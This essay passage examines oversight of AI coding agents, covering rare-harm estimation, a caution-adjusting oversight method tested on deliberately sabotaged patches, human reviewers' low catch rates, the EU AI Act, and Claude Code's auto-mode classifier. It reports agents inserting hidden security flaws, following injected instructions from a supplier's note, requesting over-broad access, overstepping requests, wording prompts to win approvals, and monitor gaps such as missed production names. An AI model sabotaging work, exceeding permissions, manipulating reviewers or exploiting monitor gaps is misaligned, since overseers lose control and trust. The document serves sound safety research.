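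In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat gives an example in which the company trains a model on past payments and blocks every payment that scores above 50. A new model trained the same way a year later performs much worse. Manapat says the main cause is that the payments blocked by the first model have no outcomes for the new one to learn from, though fraudsters also change their methods.

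His remedy is to let a random 5% of the blocked payments through. Suppose that, out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, the company lets 5,000 through, and 4,000 are fraudulent. Since the company released one in 20, about 80,000 payments above the threshold were fraudulent. The model therefore caught about 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments and missed 11%. A cheaper version releases more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The company then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release.

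Random audits of this kind would work for an agent's routine deletions. If 100 flagged deletions would each waste 200 minutes, letting 5% through without review wastes about 1,000 minutes, which may be acceptable for learning how accurate the flags are. But no sensible team would let a random command erase its only backup to calibrate the flag. Releasing such commands very rarely doesn't solve the problem, because if the chance of release is one in 10,000, a single harmful outcome counts as 10,000. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the actions with the highest scores. If the chance is zero, there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

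A team can instead ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses where it isn't. An agent calibrated on such guesses would repeat the experts' oversights. With software, a team can sometimes get better evidence by running a refused command on a copy of the repository, or by checking a month later whether anyone has used the branch the command would have deleted.

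Auditing the unflagged actions is safer, because it takes only the reviewer's time, but it is unlikely to catch a miss when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, a flagger with a 5% miss rate let five dangerous actions through among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of these reads 9,900 actions and has only a 5% chance of seeing any of the five.

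### When the tests don't resemble real use

All these estimates assume that future actions will resemble past ones. Suppose an agent passes three million varied tests, so its risk in the tests is below one in a million. If the tests left out a kind of action that makes up 1% of its real work, and one in 1,000 of those actions does harm, its overall risk is at least one in 100,000. This is ten times the supposed limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

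Kaur compared two sets of safety prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. On a common measure of wording similarity, the prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. A clean result on the prompts therefore can't be carried over to ordinary use without some further reason to think the two are alike. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Kaur adds that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, so even a realistic set of tasks may mislead.

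A better test looks for failures deliberately. Suppose a skilled tester can make 90% of unsafe models cause harm, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm to provide as much evidence when the question is whether the rate of harm is one in 1,000 or half that. But someone has to measure the tester's success rate on models already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report that rate.

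The same approach can measure a flagger's miss rate without any real disasters. If a team plants 300 dangerous commands in a simulated repository and the flagger catches all of them, its miss rate on such commands is probably below 1%. The test doesn't show how often dangerous commands occur in practice, though, and the team needs that base rate to turn a flag into a probability of harm.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

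*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extracts more information from tests that produce no harmful answers. It measures the model's probability of giving a harmful answer to each query, which can be done even when that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether a single answer was harmful. The probability can be estimated by sampling many answers or, with less compute, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the paper studies how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

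They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The next table gives an invented example.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces harm |
|---|---|
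| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

The two measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecasts for the next two increases are about 10^−2.7 and 10^−1.8. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer, yet by the second forecast, some query would produce one about once in 60 tries.

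Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

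The main assumption is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. That is more cautious than the aircraft example, where the trend had to continue from a failure rate of about 10^−3 to 10^−15, but a widely used model answers billions of queries and may need forecasts that extend further.

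Even a small share of risky queries matters when a system handles many of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a faster estimate of each query's risk with a forecast of the risk from unseen queries. If one query in 100,000 exceeds a given level of risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 queries will exceed it.

A team testing a coding agent could record the probability of a destructive command in each scenario, even if the agent never issued one. But someone would have to name the command in advance. The team would also be forecasting how likely the agent is to issue the command, whereas a flagger has to judge whether a command already proposed will do harm.

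### Raising caution after each mistake

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that adjusts a system's caution after every outcome, without estimating risk. In one simulation, a robot crosses a busy area, and the weight it gives to avoiding people depends on how close it has recently come to them.

Overman and Bayati apply this to AI agents in a method they call calibrated collective oversight. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. A group of overseers, such as smaller language models, also scores each action. One of the actions is the baseline, for instance doing nothing or deferring to a person. As in attainable utility preservation, the penalty Δ(a) adds up how far an action a differs from the baseline, here in the overseers' scores. The system picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ is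 its level of caution. After each action it updates λ by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where η is the step size, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the target is the share of violations that the team will tolerate. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A safe action lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 safe actions undo one violation. Caution therefore stays level when exactly one action in 20 is a violation.

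Suppose deleting the old branches has a utility of 1, leaving them has a utility of 0, and the penalty for deleting is 1.2. The agent deletes the branches if λ is below 1/1.2, or 0.83, so it deletes them when λ is 0.80. If it has just caused a violation in an unrelated task, λ is 0.895 and it leaves the branches alone. After 13 safe actions, λ falls to 0.83 and the agent would again choose to delete them, although the risk of deleting them has been the same throughout.

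The guarantee follows from the update rule. Over T actions, λ changes by η × (violations − target × T). But λ can rise only a little above the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline, because Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a violation. Writing λ_safe for that level and λ₀ for the starting value, this gives

violations ≤ target × T + (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1.

If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the system can exceed its target by at most 11 violations. With a target of 5%, it can commit at most 16 violations in 100 actions, 61 in 1,000 and 511 in 10,000, so the maximum share falls from 16% to 5.1%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline. If every overseer scores a harmful action exactly like the baseline, its penalty is zero and raising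 λ won't prevent it.

### A target met with weak overseers

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was never sabotaged and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing the patch and four random files from the project.

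For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated share of issues that a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random when to use the most thorough patch. It would use that patch just often enough to let through the same share of sabotaged patches.

| Target | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
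| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed near or below its targets, but the overseers beat random choice by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. At a target of 5%, the system solved seven more issues than the baseline would have and let 15 sabotaged patches through. The update rule can meet a target even when the overseers discriminate poorly, because it makes the agent fall back on the baseline more often.

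In an earlier version of the experiment, 30% of the best-scoring patches were sabotaged and the target was 5%. The system blocked 79% of the sabotage attempts, but it chose the baseline, which stood for deferring, on 66% of all issues. It must therefore have deferred on more than half of the issues where nothing was wrong. If each deferral were a question to a person, the reviewer would have to answer questions about roughly two-thirds of the issues.

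The method works well under one kind of shift, a temporary rise in sabotage. Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% for 100 issues and then lowered it again. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.7% before the increase, 6.1% during it and 3.8% afterwards. An alternative method, in which the overseers voted and the system adjusted the passing score, had a violation rate of 18.2% during the increase.

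They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without oversight to 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another, the violation rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2% with the same target, and the average reward fell from 435 to 332. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was slightly above 6% in both games, probably because 100 steps are too few for the early excess of violations to average out.

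### An average does not prevent the first disaster

The guarantee covers the long-run average of the losses that people observe. In the software experiment, the researchers had planted the flaws, so the system learned at once whether it had chosen a sabotaged patch. In ordinary use, a security flaw may stay hidden for years. If people notice only half of the violations and the system counts the rest as safe, the noticed rate settles at 5% while the true rate can reach 10%. Delay also weakens the guarantee, and in Overman and Bayati's analysis the bound on violations rises by 1,000 if news of a violation can arrive up to 1,000 actions late.

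The method avoids the problem of blocked actions because it needs outcomes only for the actions that the agent takes, but it assumes that the baseline is safe. If the baseline is to leave a database migration half finished, and this does damage, each violation makes the agent choose the baseline more often, which leads to more violations.

The guarantee offers almost no protection against a single catastrophe. Suppose a team sets the target at one in a million and keeps the other values from the example. The bound still allows 11 violations in the first thousand actions, because caution rises only after something has gone wrong. The team could start the system at full caution, but λ would then fall by only 0.1 over a million safe actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and suggest combining it with monitoring of individual actions.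 The theories that limit the total chance of catastrophe address this case directly, but they need a mentor and much stronger assumptions.

Calibrated collective oversight therefore suits harms that a team can survive many times and will hear about soon, such as failed builds or wrongly closed support tickets. A team can sometimes make an irreversible harm recoverable. If the agent must make a tested copy of the database before changing anything, and restoring the copy takes 200 minutes, the loss from a mistake falls from 10 million minutes to 200. The number of clean trials needed falls from 15 million to 300, provided that the agent cannot also delete the copy.

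## What human reviewers do with flagged decisions

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the dangerous action. In the cost rule, h is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops when asked. Anthropic published a measurement of h in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a custom-built environment and answered a coding agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

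Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the later figure may also partly reflect hastier testers, who may get through more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so blocking every command that either one refused would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the check had instead referred its 937 flags to the testers, and they had made the same decisions, they would have stopped 137 commands, or 13% of the total. A reviewer who saw only those flags, without all the harmless prompts around them, might have done better.

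The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read a command than a programmer whose own database is at stake, and they knew less about what it would destroy. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used the result to justify making the automated check the default. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which might have made them more careful than usual. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so these differences from ordinary work matter more than the sample size.

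Anthropic had a model examine real sessions that its safety systems had singled out, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, though the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

### What the catch rate does to the threshold

When the reviewer can make mistakes, asking is worthwhile if p > c/(hL). As in the earlier example of deleting old branches, the table assumes that a question takes two minutes and a harmful deletion wastes 200.

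| Share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops | Threshold for asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 5.9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.4% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 20% |

If asking prevents only 13.6% of the expected loss of 8 minutes, a deletion with a 4% risk no longer justifies a question. Asking takes two minutes and saves an expected 1.1 minutes or so (0.136 × 8). The agent then has to choose between deleting the branches and leaving them alone.

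Two minutes is a high estimate for someone who approves by reflex. In an experiment described below, people spent about eight seconds on each prompt. With that value for c, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, which seems to justify asking about almost everything. But the formula omits the effect of each question on how the reviewer responds to the next. Suppose 50 harmless prompts lower h from 17% to 5%, and the next command would waste 200 minutes. The prompts took about seven minutes to answer, and they add 0.12 × 200 = 24 minutes of expected loss. If the next command would instead erase the only backup, at a loss of ten million minutes, the prompts add 1.2 million minutes of expected loss.

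Improving the flagger hardly helps when the reviewer catches so few of the dangerous actions it flags. Cutting the flagger's miss rate from 10% to zero would raise the share of dangerous actions stopped from 12.2% to 13.6%. Doubling the reviewer's catch rate instead would raise it to 24.5%.

### People overlook what they rarely see

Experiments on visual search had suggested that the catch rate would be low. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets in images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it can be much stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players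 looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the change as mainly one of criterion rather than sensitivity. In the terms used for flaggers, people's discrimination stays about the same, but they raise their threshold for saying that something is there. Raising it is partly reasonable. Suppose a command contains a warning sign that is three times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with this sign is 75% likely to be dangerous. If only one in 100 commands is dangerous, that falls to about 3%, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve the command. But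 under the cost rule, a 3% risk of losing 200 minutes is well worth a closer look.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Inattention is another explanation for missed targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. The two explanations are compatible, because someone whose mind is wandering will probably give the usual answer.

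Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Programmers get similar feedback whenever they approve a command and nothing breaks. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, so expertise does not prevent it.

### Habit, false alarms and automation bias

A reviewer can also stop reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything, such as any Python program.

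*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. That is plausible, but reports of damage can't show how much a given number of false alarms reduces users' attention, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong.

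Reviewers who do read the prompts may defer to the AI system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews decades of research on this tendency, known as automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Under an escalation scheme, a person who relies on flags may stop checking unflagged actions, and may approve a flagged one because the agent that proposed it is usually right.

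A high refusal rate does not prove that human review is good, because people who overrule a machine often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Police in London made the opposite error and judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

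### Newer experiments with AI agents

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action approved these seven in 96 of 238 cases (40%). They did distinguish between them, approving 88% of unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of public posts revealing that the user was travelling.

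In a second group, a model let eight of the eighteen actions through and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of justified flags from 39% to 70%, but people still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than in the first group. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing false alarms helped. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case showing people fewer would make little difference to their attention.

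Participants in a third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them, so asking did not stop most of these actions. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Programmers can be confident in work they have barely checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed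 the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they didn't. Skill in Python helped them fix defects, but experience with AI agents did not.

Another third of the tasks contained an obvious failure. Programmers who met a hidden defect right after an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing an obvious failure may keep people alert only briefly.

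In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the reviewer sees. Participants shown a plain prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests. The next table compares this with the other catch rates.

| Experiment | How often something was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defect in one task in three | 39% |
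| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | One request in two | 45% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |

People caught the smallest share of unsafe requests in the experiments where those requests were rarest, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and what counted as a failure, so rarity may explain only part of the difference in catch rates. A catch rate from a test in which half the requests are unsafe probably overstates how often people would catch an agent that proposes something dangerous once a month.

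### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Users approve 97% of single permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Perhaps people engage with a plan because it describes something they care about, whereas a single command is one technical step among hundreds. Reviewing plans also leaves more time for each decision. Sixty commands at eight seconds each take eight minutes, enough to read one plan properly.

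But the two rates don't measure the same thing. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too elaborate or uses the wrong library, and most single commands deserve approval. To find out whether people are better at catching danger in plans, researchers would have to hide dangerous steps in both plans and single prompts and compare the catch rates.

A plan also leaves out details. "Remove stale branches" sounds harmless, but the agent may build a pattern that matches too many branches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The commands therefore have to be checked against the reviewed plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping limits in place when an agent changes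 its plan. The agent could then run the commands that fit the approved plan and ask again when one goes further, provided that something other than the agent judges whether they fit.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 deployed systems and found that most ask users about single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, is an exception that lets users comment on a plan before approving it.

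### Better context and planted tests

Hossain and colleagues start from a case where no single command looks wrong. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the harm.

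They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

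Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated difference between the last two displays ranges from a 20-point drop in unsafe approvals to a four-point rise. Reviewers who saw the consequence still approved seven of 30 requests whose danger depended on several linked steps, the same number as with the log.

The extra reading time is worthwhile. For a deletion with a 4% risk of losing 200 minutes, the short description leaves an expected loss of 0.55 × 0.04 × 200 = 4.4 minutes and takes 0.3 minutes to answer. Stating the consequence reduces the expected loss to 1.9 minutes and raises the answering time to 0.6 minutes, so the total falls from 4.7 to 2.5 minutes.

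Planted test cases make targets less rare for reviewers. Many airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students looking for rare letters. In one experiment they mixed 50 planted cases into 150 real ones, and the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. When all the planted targets were of one type, however, students became no better at finding the other type.

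A team could plant dangerous commands among an agent's prompts, changing only the text, as Anthropic did. Reviewers who learn to expect deletions might still miss a leaked password. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, one prompt in four would be fake, but fewer would still be enough to measure h. If reviewers catch 14 of 100 planted commands, their true catch rate is probably between 8% and 22%.

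Other remedies have a poor record. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no more effective than having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on another set of seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. But in Anthropic's study, even testers early in a session caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so fresh reviewers alone would still approve most of them.

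### Can the reviewer understand the plan?

To refuse a bad plan, a reviewer has to notice the relevant step, understand it and foresee where it leads, and attention helps only with noticing. Green points out that organisations adopt algorithms because they outperform people at some task, then ask those same people to check the results, which can be harder than doing the task. If people approve only plans they fully understand, the agent can't propose anything much better than they would have thought of themselves, but approving plans they don't understand provides little protection.

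There are options between these extremes, because a reviewer can often judge an action's effect without understanding the method. The user in the invoice example only needs to know that the file contains the raw rows, not how the agent built it. But something has to verify that the rows are there, and leaving this to the agent is risky.

The agent can influence the reviewer's decision without lying. Suppose it can describe the same command as "Tidy up stale branches?", which people approve 95% of the time, or as "Delete 14 remote branches, three of them changed this week?", which they approve 60% of the time. If training rewards the agent for approvals, it will learn to use the first wording, even if nobody intended it to persuade. Steven Byrnes's button is meant to avoid this by sending the supervisor a record of the system's internal state instead of a description the system words itself.

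Current agents offer nothing so complete, but the same principle applies to ordinary prompts. Showing the exact command instead of the agent's description helps less than one might expect, because the agent wrote the command too. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Hossain and colleagues instead take their facts from a separate monitor that records where each file came from and never reads the agent's account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer sees no statement of the consequence and may be reassured by that.

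Nobody could read a full record of the system's internal state, so a tool would have to select what the supervisor sees. That selection can influence the supervisor's answer as much as wording does.

Careless approvals can also do lasting damage if developers train on them, a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers approved dangerous commands 86% of the time, so a flagger trained on their answers would learn that most dangerous commands are acceptable. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* makes a similar argument about research ethics committees, whose members may rely too much on a model that learns from their feedback how to please them.

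### What European law requires of the overseer

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Its provider has to enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
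- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

The EU has postponed these duties. *Article 14* will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

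Green's criticism predates the final Act but applies to this kind of rule. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, including the Commission's original proposal. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. For example, making people aware of automation bias does not remove it, since the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

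Green also objects that such rules make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to the person who makes the final decision. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm.

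*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions under which oversight can work: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. It finds requirements matching several of these in Article 14. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse, and the command was clearly dangerous, so most of the failures probably came from inattention. Attention is also the condition a provider can do least to guarantee, though a display that states the consequence or fewer prompts may help.

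Another reply is that the law doesn't require a person to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 concerns someone outside the normal chain of decisions who can step in, and that this person may protect people better than one who approves everything with little scrutiny. This fits the evidence on constant prompts. But an outside supervisor also watches for rare failures, so the low-prevalence effect still applies. A supervisor who steps in after nine seconds is also too late if the database has already been deleted.

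Green accepts that better design might improve oversight and says that how much is an open empirical question. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could therefore supply the information, the training and the stop button, and the overseer might still refuse only one dangerous command in seven. Testing the overseer with planted commands would reveal this before the system went into use. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence.

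## How deployed coding agents decide which actions to stop

Users of coding agents approve nearly every command, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hand most approval decisions to a second model. Anthropic's version, auto mode, is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions.

### From a command to a verdict

When a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, each action the agent proposes goes through up to three checks, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

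1. Claude Code runs an action at once if it uses a tool that can't change anything, such as one for reading or searching files, or if it matches a rule the user has written. In auto mode it suspends the broadest of those rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo through version control.
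3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a separate model called the classifier.

A command that deletes remote branches goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the command, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the deletion runs. If it is yes, the same model gets the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer is final. The second stage can release a flagged action, but it can't catch one that the first stage wrongly allowed, because it receives only flagged actions.

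When auto mode blocks a deletion, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent may decide to ask the user, but Claude Code itself goes back to asking for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most flags in auto mode therefore stop an action without referring it to the user. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, so more depends on the classifier.

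### Where the classifier's idea of danger comes from

The classifier works from written rules, a description of what it may trust, and the general knowledge of the language model behind it. In March it had more than 20 rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it elsewhere, weaken security, run untrusted code or bypass review. The current documentation lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action.

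Some of these rules describe general warning signs, such as irreversibility and uncertainty. One blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Another blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value the classifier can't find. That block clears once the agent writes out the actual path.

By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the remote repositories already configured for it. An organisation can add its own servers and storage by describing them in ordinary prose, which Anthropic advises writing as if for a new engineer. Claude Code ignores such entries in the project's own settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. The default rules have gaps. For example, a server counts as production if "prod" is a separate word in its name,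 which covers "prod-db" but misses "webprod01".

The classifier uses general knowledge to judge actions its rules don't cover. When somebody at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch using general knowledge of what such a role permits.

People continue to revise the rules. In March, the defaults blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, and now they allow it. Anthropic changed its view of whether such a push deserves a block, though the danger presumably stayed the same.

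### Nine misses in 52 cases

Anthropic published these error rates in March, for a classifier that ran on an older model than today's:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, or about nine, so its true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

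The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't say. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop 93 of them and block about 85,000 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop 83 and block about 4,000 harmless actions, which raises the share of correct flags from 0.1% to 2%.

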